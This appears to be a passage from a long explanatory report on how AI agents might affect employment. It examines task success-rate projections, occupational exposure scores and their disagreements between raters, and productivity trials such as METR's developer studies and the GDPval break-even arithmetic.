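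The researchers used GPT-4 to select the O*NET tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They wrote up to two specific examples for each of 6,648 of these tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings, from 1 to 9, of how a manager would see the answers. A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better.

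On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' rate of scoring 7 or more rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Task length had little effect on success, far less than the required quality did. From a starting success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by only 6.6 percentage points.

| Standard, without edits | Success, all models and tasks | Projected for 2030, best models | Time for failures to halve |
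|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Superior (9) | 27% | 78–91% | 3.2–4.5 years |

The projections assume that the odds of success keep growing at a constant rate. A success rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% means 2.33 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.56 in 15 months. By a rough calculation, another four and a half years at that rate would bring them to about 11.5 to 1, or 92% success. This result depends heavily on the constant rate, and success will level off earlier if some tasks stay out of reach for a reason that more training doesn't fix. Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

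Time horizons are a poor measure of progress here. The length of task models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 1.6 months at the superior standard, compared with 2.7 months at the minimal standard, even though failures halved more slowly at the superior standard. When success hardly depends on task length, a tiny improvement lets a model reach the same success rate on far longer tasks. The researchers therefore prefer to track the success rate.

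The tasks were also easier to attempt than ordinary work. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words of text, without opening files or talking to anyone. A minimally sufficient answer may be only part of what an employer needs.

### When longer means harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It therefore decided against reporting a time horizon.

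The three results are compatible because tasks can be long for different reasons. A long METR task typically involves a chain of discoveries. For example, an engineer fixes one fault in a complex system, which exposes another that makes sense only to someone who remembers the first. METR excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it, and treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In the FutureTech survey, by contrast, a task might take a person half a day because of the reading and typing, which a model does in seconds.

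The RLI mixes trades, and a model's success on a project depends more on the tools and skills required than on the project's length. Current models can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, though a professional may do either quickly. Yet models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. If many short projects require skills that models lack and many long ones require skills they have, the average success rate can rise with length even if longer projects are harder within each trade.

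Mertens and colleagues tested other explanations for the difference between their results and METR's. On the same scale, METR's curve is four times as steep as theirs, so a tenfold increase in task length would cut success from 60% to about 34% on METR's curve, compared with 53% on theirs. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Errors in workers' estimates of task length could explain the gap only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. The researchers suspect that the gap comes from the kind of task tested. Their own data support this, since success fell significantly with length in computing and management but showed no clear relation to it in healthcare or legal work.

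### Twenty steps at 95%

Long tasks are usually expected to be hard for agents because errors compound, which also makes a chain of steps risky to delegate. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the result, the agent succeeds 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. Over 40 steps, its success rate falls to about 13%. To succeed 90% of the time over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

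Steps in real tasks are not independent, partly because some tasks suit an agent better than others. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half its 20-step tasks and 91% on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 82% of the first group and 15% of the second, or 48% overall. GPT-5 always completed some tasks and never completed others, which looks more like this pattern than like independent errors at each step.

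Mistakes can also raise the error rate at later steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments showing this effect in models that answer without first reasoning at length. The model Qwen3's accuracy held up much better over 100 turns when it reasoned before answering.

Correcting errors raises the success rate. If the agent in the example catches and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps are left with an uncorrected error, and it succeeds 82% of the time. Kwa and colleagues credit the growth in time horizons partly to models adapting better to their mistakes. But an agent needs some sign that it has made a mistake. A failed test reveals a bug in a program, whereas nothing alerted the agent in the accounting test to the $23,500 it had left in the wrong category. Simply telling a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

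### From a curve to a workforce forecast

Extrapolating the curve can give a rough date for when agents will be able to do a given kind of task. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.1 doublings from a 40-hour week. Agents would complete half of month-long software tasks by mid-2027 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or around the start of 2028 at the older pace of seven months. If the estimate of the current horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date moves by only about four months at the faster pace. The larger uncertainty is whether the pace will last. It could slow if computing power becomes harder to add, or increase if AI speeds up its own development, as METR thinks could already be happening at Anthropic.

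Mertens and colleagues find the rising tide somewhat reassuring, because gradual progress gives workers and governments several years to adapt. But employers may not respond gradually. In the FutureTech data, agents reach any given success rate on tasks ten times as long only about nine months later (3.3 doublings of 2.7 months). If firms hand over work only once agents succeed 90% of the time, one-hour and ten-hour tasks could pass that mark within a year of each other.

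The curve also can't show when agents will be reliable enough for work where one mistake in a hundred is too many. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the common reading of METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. Most of the tasks in the FutureTech survey take a person between one and ten hours, so a time horizon that grows from a week to a month would make few more of them feasible for AI. For office work of that length, a forecaster would learn more from the share of AI results that an employer could use without edits.

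## Exposure: which tasks AI could speed up

Exposure is the share of an occupation's work that AI could speed up substantially at equal quality. Economists use it to examine premise 2 of the argument for falling employment, that the tasks agents can complete make up a large share of paid work. It is an imperfect measure of this because raters only read a short description of each task and judge whether a person with AI could finish it much sooner. Nobody carries out the task, as an agent would in a capability test, and the person may still do a good part of the work.

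Exposure also differs from adoption and from job loss. One O\*NET task, authorising drug refills and giving prescription details to pharmacies, is fully exposed according to the most widely used scores. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic, agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it. If clinics did start using AI for refills, the exposure score would be the same whether they gave staff more time with patients or didn't replace the next person who left.

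### Could a language model halve the time?

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, wrote the rubric on which most later exposure research rests. A rater takes a task and decides whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, at equal quality. Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The rater then chooses one of four classes:

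- E0: the model would save little or no time, or the quality would drop.
- E1: a person could halve the time with the model alone, in a chat window.
- E2: the model alone would not be enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time.
- E3: a person could halve the time if the system could also handle images.

Translating a letter would be E1, and repairing a boiler would be E0. Summarising last month's sales from a company's internal database would be E2, because a chatbot can't access the database. Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis.

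*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) counts a task as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half. The paper calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters find it easy to interpret. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 40%, the task doesn't count as exposed, even if thousands of people do it all day. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) adapts the rubric to allow for partial exposure, which avoids this problem but requires raters to make finer guesses.

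The rubric also describes an old system. Massenkoff and McCrory note that E1 assumes a language model that accepts at most 2,000 words of input and has no access to recent facts. In 2023, an agent that opens files and searches the web was software that someone might build, so tasks it could speed up belonged in E2.

Both people and GPT-4 applied the rubric. Most of the human raters were contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and they usually rated a general activity without knowing which occupation it came from. This caused some odd results, because O\*NET groups cashing cheques in a casino and emailing an online shopper's order confirmation under one activity, though only the second can be done entirely on a computer.

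The human raters and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. Each put about 15% of tasks in that class, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for E1 alone, but it rose to 0.65 when E2 counted as well. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed much more about what AI might eventually help with than about what a chatbot could already do.

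### From tasks to an occupation's score

To score an occupation, researchers first give each class a number. E0 counts as 0 and E1 as 1. E2 and E3 count as δ, a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much credit a task gets for a speed-up that depends on further software. The occupation's score is the sum, over all its tasks, of

share of working time × weight of the task's class

Suppose a job consists of an E1 task that takes 50% of the time, an E2 task that takes 30%, and an E0 task that takes 20%. Its score is 0.50 with δ = 0, 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 with δ = ½, and 0.80 with δ = 1.

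These numbers don't measure how much of the job AI will take over or how much time it will save. If every exposed task took exactly half as long, this worker would save 25% of the week with a chatbot alone and 40% once the extra software existed.

Eloundou and colleagues had no data on how much time workers spend on each task, so they gave tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of supplementary ones. They acknowledge that this crude weighting gives barbers a fairly high score. Mouchel and colleagues instead weight tasks by their estimated share of working time.

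With δ = ½, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. These became the standard figures in the debate about AI and jobs. They are estimates of what an early-2023 model could have sped up when combined with software that mostly did not exist. The 10% threshold is also low. In an occupation that only just reaches it, AI might save a worker two hours in a 40-hour week if all tasks take about equal time.

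The second figure depends heavily on δ. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but up to 49% had half or more exposed when the extra software counted in full.

Mouchel and colleagues tested the same choice on newer ratings. Seven open-weight AI models rated every O\*NET task for a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's login. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5.

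| Weight δ for E2 and E3 | GPT-4's ratings, 2023 | Newer models' ratings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 36.2 million are about 28% of workers, more than the headline figure of 19%, probably because GPT-4's ratings were a little higher than the human ones.

Whether exposure has risen since 2023 depends on the row of the table. Most of the newer models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did, as expected now that agents can use a browser and a spreadsheet. But they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 and E3, compared with GPT-4's 41%, because they were much less likely to rate a task as exposed on the basis of software that does not exist yet.

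Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right value of δ. This is true in general, but a study's purpose can narrow the choice. Someone who wants to know which workers employers could do without this year should set δ close to 0, while someone planning training courses for the 2030s has good reason to set it close to 1. Neither can make much use of a published figure without knowing its δ.

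### Who does the rating

The choice of rater matters about as much. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the 2023 rubric to identical tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The average occupation's exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and two models gave the same label as little as 57% of the time. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51%.

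The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists' exposure to AI was 10% in GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude 4.5's, all for the same tasks. GPT-4's rating could be lower partly because it was judging an older system, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 are of about the same generation and their ratings still differ by some 30 percentage points.

These differences can affect the results of employment research. When Yin and colleagues switched raters and kept everything else the same, the estimated effect of exposure on county employment changed from a significant fall to a small, insignificant rise.

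One possible cause is the rubric. To choose between E0 and E2, a rater has to imagine software and decide whether it would work, and models may differ in how capable they judge that software to be. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) offers some support for this. It scores O\*NET tasks by how feasible it would be for a model to learn them through reinforcement learning. Occupation scores from three recent models correlated at about 0.97, though one model averaged 33 points and the other two 29. The models could also agree and be wrong, since those trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes about what a paralegal does.

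Scores from different research teams disagree too. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Morgan Frank and colleagues compared a decade of exposure measures. The scores correlated weakly with one another, sometimes negatively, and none predicted unemployment risk well by itself. A combination of five explained about 30% of the variation in that risk between occupations.

Some of the differences between the scores are reasonable, because the older scores cover other technologies. A warehouse packer may be highly exposed to robots but barely exposed to chatbots, and Eloundou and colleagues found that their score correlates negatively with exposure to robots. A weak correlation between two scores for language models would be much more worrying.

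A single score per occupation also hides differences between the people in it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scores individual job advertisements and finds that exposure varies with seniority within an occupation. A junior analyst who cleans data all day and a senior analyst who presents to clients have the same job title in O\*NET, so they get the same occupation-level score.

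The ranking of broad occupational groups varies less across studies than their exposure scores do. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and Javadian Sabet, 2026) averages the 2023 scores by major group. Computing and mathematics has the highest average, 0.74, and construction the lowest, 0.07. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric but has the same groups at the top and bottom.

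The evidence for premise 2 is therefore good for computing and office work, poor for construction, and too dependent on δ and the rater to give a percentage for the whole economy. Even a reliable percentage would support only a weaker version of the premise. If AI halves the time a bookkeeper needs to reconcile an account, an agent can't necessarily reconcile it alone, as the accounting test in the first section showed.

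### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory tried to get closer to actual work by counting a task only if people already use AI for it. They matched anonymised records of Claude use to O\*NET tasks. Mouchel and colleagues write the resulting score for a task as a product of three terms:

(at least 100 work-related uses) × (2023 score of at least 0.5) × a

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The last term, a, runs from 0.5, when people use Claude as a helper, to 1, when Claude does the task automatically. An occupation's observed exposure is the average over its tasks, weighted by time.

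In the three-task job above, suppose people often use Claude to help with the first task, but the records contain almost no use of Claude for the second. The first task adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second adds nothing because Claude is so rarely used for it, and the third adds nothing because its 2023 score is 0. The job's observed exposure is 0.25, compared with 0.65 on the 2023 measure.

Real occupations also have large gaps between potential and observed exposure. By the 2023 scores, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematics, but observed exposure was 33%. (Frank and Javadian Sabet's 0.74 for the same group also comes from the 2023 scores, and much of the difference is probably due to how they weight occupations.) Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had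 none.

Official projections give the measure some support, though they may turn out to be wrong. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth 0.6 percentage points lower between 2024 and 2034. The 2023 scores alone have no such relationship with the projections.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, also trace part of the link with projected growth to who uses Claude. Computing and mathematical occupations produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from business customers, but account for only 3.4% of US employment. Adjusting for this shrank the link by 45%. They also found that Anthropic's consumer and business records gave opposite signs for the relationship between exposure and employment, even with the same statistical method.

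Their adjustment divides each occupation's score by how overrepresented the occupation is on the platform. This could remove real exposure along with the bias, since programmers, for example, use Claude heavily partly because it is good at programming. Yin and Ogut treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as two ends of a range, which seems safer.

The measure misses use of other companies' products. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who often rely on specialised legal services. The gap would matter more for employment if a firm closed its support desk and installed another vendor's agent, because the work would be fully automated but would not appear in Claude's records. Yin and Ogut therefore regard usage data as better evidence of AI helping its users than of AI replacing workers.

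Because of the second bracket, a task that GPT-4 put in E0 in 2023 can never have observed exposure, however many people now use Claude for it. So far the filter removes little, because tasks in that class account for only 3% of Claude use. It will matter more as agents take on work that seemed beyond AI in 2023, a change that an updated measure ought to detect. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that a similar mixed score can't be independent evidence of adoption because it includes theoretical exposure.

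Among the tasks that pass the filter, the 2023 score barely predicts which ones people use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues compared pairs of these tasks, one with recorded Claude use and one without. The 2023 score ranked the task with recorded use higher about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while their newer ratings did so 64% to 67% of the time.

### Scores built for agents

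The 2023 rubric treats tasks one at a time, but an agent can carry work from one task to the next. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee that scores occupations at five stages of AI, from older machine learning to agents. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, go further and score how far an agent can do a job's tasks without handing them back to a person. Each task contributes

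importance × capability × coverage × adoption

to the occupation's score. Capability is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well agents do the work, and adoption is an assumed level for the region and year.

Coverage, the new part, starts at 1 and falls by 25% if the task requires live negotiation or rapport, by 30% if it carries legal accountability, by 40% if someone has to be physically present, and by 20% if it often involves emergencies or unusual cases. The discounts multiply, so a task that involves both negotiation and legal accountability has a coverage of 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.53.

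Gupta and Kumar discount a task's coverage if the task needs a person. This is sensible, since task lists tend to leave out coordination, but their method barely applies the idea. It searches task descriptions for keywords such as "negotiate". Only one of the 15 tasks listed for sales representatives of services triggers a discount, which leaves the occupation's average coverage at 0.98. Sorting out a client's problems after a sale gets full coverage because its description contains none of the keywords. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that this method overstates coverage.

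The adoption term also blurs the difference between what agents could do and what employers will do. Gupta and Kumar's published assumptions imply 2030 adoption of about 0.91 in San Francisco and 0.69 in New York, so the same job would score about a quarter lower in New York. Their main result, that 93.2% of 236 occupations reach "moderate" risk in San Francisco by 2030, depends partly on that assumed adoption.

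Judges are among the occupations highlighted as exposed, with scores between 0.43 and 0.47. They do a great deal of reading and reasoning, and AI does well on benchmarks of both. But the discount for legal accountability is only 30%, even though the law can bar AI agents from deciding cases altogether.

Mouchel and colleagues account for agents by updating the rubric and changing how raters apply it. Each of the seven models breaks a task into two to five steps and labels the whole task according to the steps that take up most of the time. For example, an agent that drafts the summary of a two-hour site inspection in seconds does not halve the time the inspection takes. The models also read news and research passages about current AI and descriptions of working conditions. With this extra material and the breakdown into steps, the models put 39.0 million workers above a score of 0.5, compared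 with 69.0 million without them.

### Same score, different prospects

The 2023 exposure scores for general paediatricians and market research analysts are almost identical, at 0.48 and 0.50, so a government that used them to decide who needs retraining would treat the two jobs alike. But an analyst can gather data, analyse it and write the report on a computer, while a paediatrician has to examine children in person.

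When Mouchel and colleagues combined their newer ratings, giving more weight to the models that best matched Claude use, paediatricians fell to 0.05 and analysts rose to 0.89. Both changes are surely in the right direction, though 0.05 looks too low. An AI system can save doctors some of the time they spend writing notes and letters, even if it can't halve the time for a whole appointment. Nearly a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use got an E0 in this version of the index, most of them because they include some drafting within work that is slow for another reason. Mouchel and colleagues had people annotate a selected set of tasks during development, but they don't count this as evidence that the labels are correct.

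Better ratings would separate these two occupations, but not jobs that truly have the same exposure. An insurance adjuster and a translator who each spend half their time on tasks that AI can speed up would both score 0.50. The adjuster's exposed tasks are routine forms, and the disputed claims that remain take years of experience to settle. The translator's exposed task is the translating itself, which leaves formatting and proofreading that many more people could do.

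Klein Teeselink and Carey tested this distinction using job advertisements from 39 countries, according to Lund and colleagues. Automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses when it lowered the expertise needed for the remaining work, but not when it raised that expertise. The study uses the 2023 scores as its main measure of exposure, so errors in those scores also affect its results. If the pattern holds, the translator is at much greater risk than the adjuster, although an employer who cuts the hours for both jobs may still need fewer adjusters.

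## Productivity: time and output when people work with AI

Premise 3 of the argument for falling employment is that agents still save time or money after people have checked and corrected the agents' work. Exposure scores can't show whether this is true, because the raters only imagine how much faster someone would be with AI. Researchers have to observe people at work, and their results depend on which of four quantities they measure.

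Suppose a market analyst works 40 hours a week and writes two summaries that take four hours each. If an agent drafts them, each takes two hours, including the analyst's corrections.

- The time saved on one task is two hours, or 50%.
- Output per worker rises much less. The analyst has gained four hours in a 40-hour week, enough to produce about 11% more if the mix of work stays the same.
- The value of the output need not rise in step with its quantity. If the analyst spends the four hours on two extra summaries that nobody asked for, the number of summaries doubles but the employer has little more to sell.
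- The cost per accepted result is what the employer spends on the agent, the checking and the rewriting, divided by the number of summaries good enough to use.

An employer deciding whether to have AI write summaries should care most about the cost per accepted summary. Most trials instead measure the time saved on one task, probably because it is the easiest to record.

### Trying, checking and redoing

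Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what a professional would gain by trying a model first on the office tasks in GDPval. The professional gives the task to the model, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. On average this takes

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − success rate) × human time

In one example, a professional needs 7 hours to do a task and 1.5 hours to review a model's attempt, and does the task unaided if the model fails. The model's running time is negligible. If the model succeeds half the time, the professional spends an average of 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 hours and saves two. At a success rate of 16%, the average is 1.5 + 0.84 × 7, or about 7.4 hours, which is longer than doing the task unaided. The professional breaks even when the success rate equals review time divided by human time, here 1.5 / 7, or about 21%.

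GDPval's tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109. The break-even rate, meaning the share of model outputs that must be usable for trying the model first to save time, was therefore about 27%. The table shows how fast professionals worked with each of four OpenAI models, as a multiple of their speed without AI. A figure below 1 means they were slower with the model.

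| Model | Success rate | No checking | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced a deliverable in under five minutes, 90 times as fast as a professional, but checking and redoing the work reduced the speed gain to 12%. In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. Each extra try adds to the gain only if the success rate is above break-even; otherwise, as with GPT-4o, it adds to the loss.

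Patwardhan and colleagues assume that every try has the same chance of success. They suspect this is too pessimistic, since a professional would improve the instructions after a failure. The assumption could also be too optimistic, because METR found software tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, and retrying such a task only adds reviewing.

The best GDPval score has since risen to roughly 74%, which by the same formula makes the professional about 1.9 times as fast. Even with a model that never failed, the speedup would be only 3.7 times (404 / 109) if each review still took 109 minutes. Any further gain would have to come from shorter reviews.

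Review time varies widely. Evaluators in the first round of the RLI spent 11 minutes on a judgment, which would put the break-even rate below 2% for the median project, though a client about to pay would probably spend longer on review. The formula leaves out the time managers spend reviewing people's work. If the 7-hour task needs 1.5 hours of review whether a person or an AI does it, the break-even rate falls from 21% to about 18% (1.5 / 8.5).

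Saving time with AI does not always save money. Having a professional do a GDPval task cost $361. GPT-5's fees came to less than a dollar per task, but the reviewer's time cost $86. If the professional keeps trying the model until a version passes, each accepted result costs about $222 with GPT-5 and about $690 with GPT-4o. Agents on long projects cost far more to run. Freelancers charged $200 for the median RLI project, and the best success rate so far is 15.8%. At that rate, an attempt saves money only if the fees and checking together cost less than about $32, far below the $150 cap on Claude Fable 5's fees.

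Mistakes that the reviewer misses add a further cost. Trying GPT-5 once saves about $55 per GDPval task, but based on the experts' ratings, about 1.8% of its deliverables contained a catastrophic mistake. If reviewers missed all of these, an average loss of $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving. If they caught nine in ten, the average loss would have to be $30,000, which a wrong diagnosis could plausibly cause.

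### Trials of chat assistants

The formula can only estimate what people would save. The first large studies of people using language models at work appeared in 2023 and tested assistants that suggest text for a person to use. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that was introducing an assistant in stages, so they could compare staff who already had it with staff still waiting for it. Those with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled staff resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing.

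A likely reason is that the assistant passed on the best staff's practices to everyone else, as *Generative AI in Action* (2026) notes in its review of this research. The paper itself reports a field experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Staff who had the assistant replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, so customers had to type less. But the assistant seems to have disrupted how top performers worked.

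In a randomised trial published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and brief reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. At that speed, a person can write 67% more documents per hour (1 / 0.6), provided there is always another document to write.

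Such trials give clean results partly because the work is short and self-contained. Researchers still use the format. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), for example, three survey companies recruited participants from their panels, and the whole session took about 20 minutes.

### Developers who were slower but felt faster

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with longer and more realistic work and got the opposite result. It recruited 16 software developers who, according to Fortune, had an average of five years' experience. They listed tasks they meant to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

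The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after the trial, they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who later analysed coding at Anthropic, attributes this error partly to inexperience with AI tools. The work could also have felt faster because waiting for a model and reading its code are less tiring than writing the code.

Based on the formula, one possible reason for the slowdown is that these developers knew their projects well enough to do the tasks quickly themselves, so they had little time to save. Suppose an expert needs only three hours for the 7-hour task in the earlier example, but checking the model's version still takes 1.5 hours. The model then has to succeed half the time for the expert to break even, compared with 21% of the time for someone who needs seven hours. The same reasoning fits the finding that novices gained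 the most among the support staff.

The gap between perceived and measured time savings matters because much of the newer evidence on agents comes from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling* reports that the median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value. To illustrate the difference, METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time to build by hand, but that the researcher might never have thought worth building.

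Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those keen on AI tools were probably more likely to answer, so the speed figure is a poor guide to the typical worker. The value figure is a little better because people were asked about what an employer pays for, but they still had to guess how much they would have produced without AI.

### Developers who won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial to repeat its measurement with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. By then many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit and run a whole project. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9%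 more.

METR does not trust these estimates, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to join. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

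Keeping some tasks out of a trial can distort its result. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%.

METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, though it is unclear by how much. Agents also make time harder to record, because several developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers also said their code quality or amount of testing differed between the AI and no-AI conditions. METR is considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back tasks, but even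 more developers might refuse to join.

An employer has less trouble with refusals because it decides who gets the tools. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) analyses a randomised trial of a customer service AI agent that Alibaba ran in August 2024. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats over 17 days. Workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on the chats it was eligible to take and handled the rest themselves, while the control group handled every chat themselves. Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats whether or not the agent had conducted them, so workers lost no income by using it.

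In a setup like Alibaba's, chats per worker can rise without anyone working faster, because the agent conducts some of the chats. Such a setup is closer to premise 3 than a chat assistant is, and an employer could respond by hiring fewer people. The trial can't show whether Alibaba hired fewer people, because the company gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, leaving no comparison group.

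*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) uses records of METR staff's work with coding agents to compare the estimated time for each task with and without AI. It estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven people. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain because people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do best, and may ask for things they would never have done by hand.

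### From a task to a week

Productivity gains measured on a single task are smaller when spread over a whole job. The fraction of the week a worker saves is the task's share of the week multiplied by the fraction of the task's time that AI saves. If AI halves the time spent on a task that fills 20% of the week, the worker saves 10% of the week, or four hours out of 40. An agent that did the task perfectly and needed no checking would save 20% of the week, so the worker could produce at most 25% more (1 / 0.8).

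The 2023 results are therefore closer to each other than they look. Support staff spend most of their day resolving issues, so a 14% gain per hour should raise their weekly output by almost as much. If professionals spend a quarter of their time on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, a 40% saving on that writing frees 10% of the week, enough to produce about 11% more.

Saving one worker time may also create work for another. If the market analyst writes two extra summaries and a manager spends half an hour reading each, the manager loses an hour. A team can produce drafts much faster and still deliver no more to its clients if the same editor or lawyer has to approve everything.

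People don't have to wait while an agent works, so a task can take much less of their time than its total duration suggests. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, which works for an hour, and then 20 minutes checking the result. The task takes 90 minutes from start to finish but only 30 minutes of the developer's attention, and the developer can supervise other agents in the meantime. A trial that records only the time from start to finish would leave out most of this gain. The gain lasts only as long as the developer can keep track of all the agents and check their work properly.

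Premise 3 is therefore probably true now for many office tasks, since the best success rates on GDPval are far above the break-even rate. It is doubtful for most of the freelance projects in the RLI, where an attempt would have to cost very little to be worthwhile. For whole jobs, the trials of chat assistants point to savings closer to 10% than 40%. Agents have probably increased these savings, though no trial has yet measured a full week of work with them.

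### Forty-five times as much code

Software companies often measure productivity by the amount of code. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company reported that each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code on an average day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions in September. Montoro notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that went into use without human changes.

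The size of the gain depends heavily on the unit. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* earlier reported a 67% rise in pull requests merged per engineer per day. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review, and it can contain ten lines or ten thousand. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code per person per day as in earlier years. According to *The State of AI*, the company added that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

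Coding is also only part of an engineer's job. Kwa uses a standard economic model to estimate how the eightfold increase affects the total output of a researcher at Anthropic. In the model, output depends on both code and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level (the square root of 8). The gain is less than eightfold because additional code is worth less when the other work hasn't grown with it.

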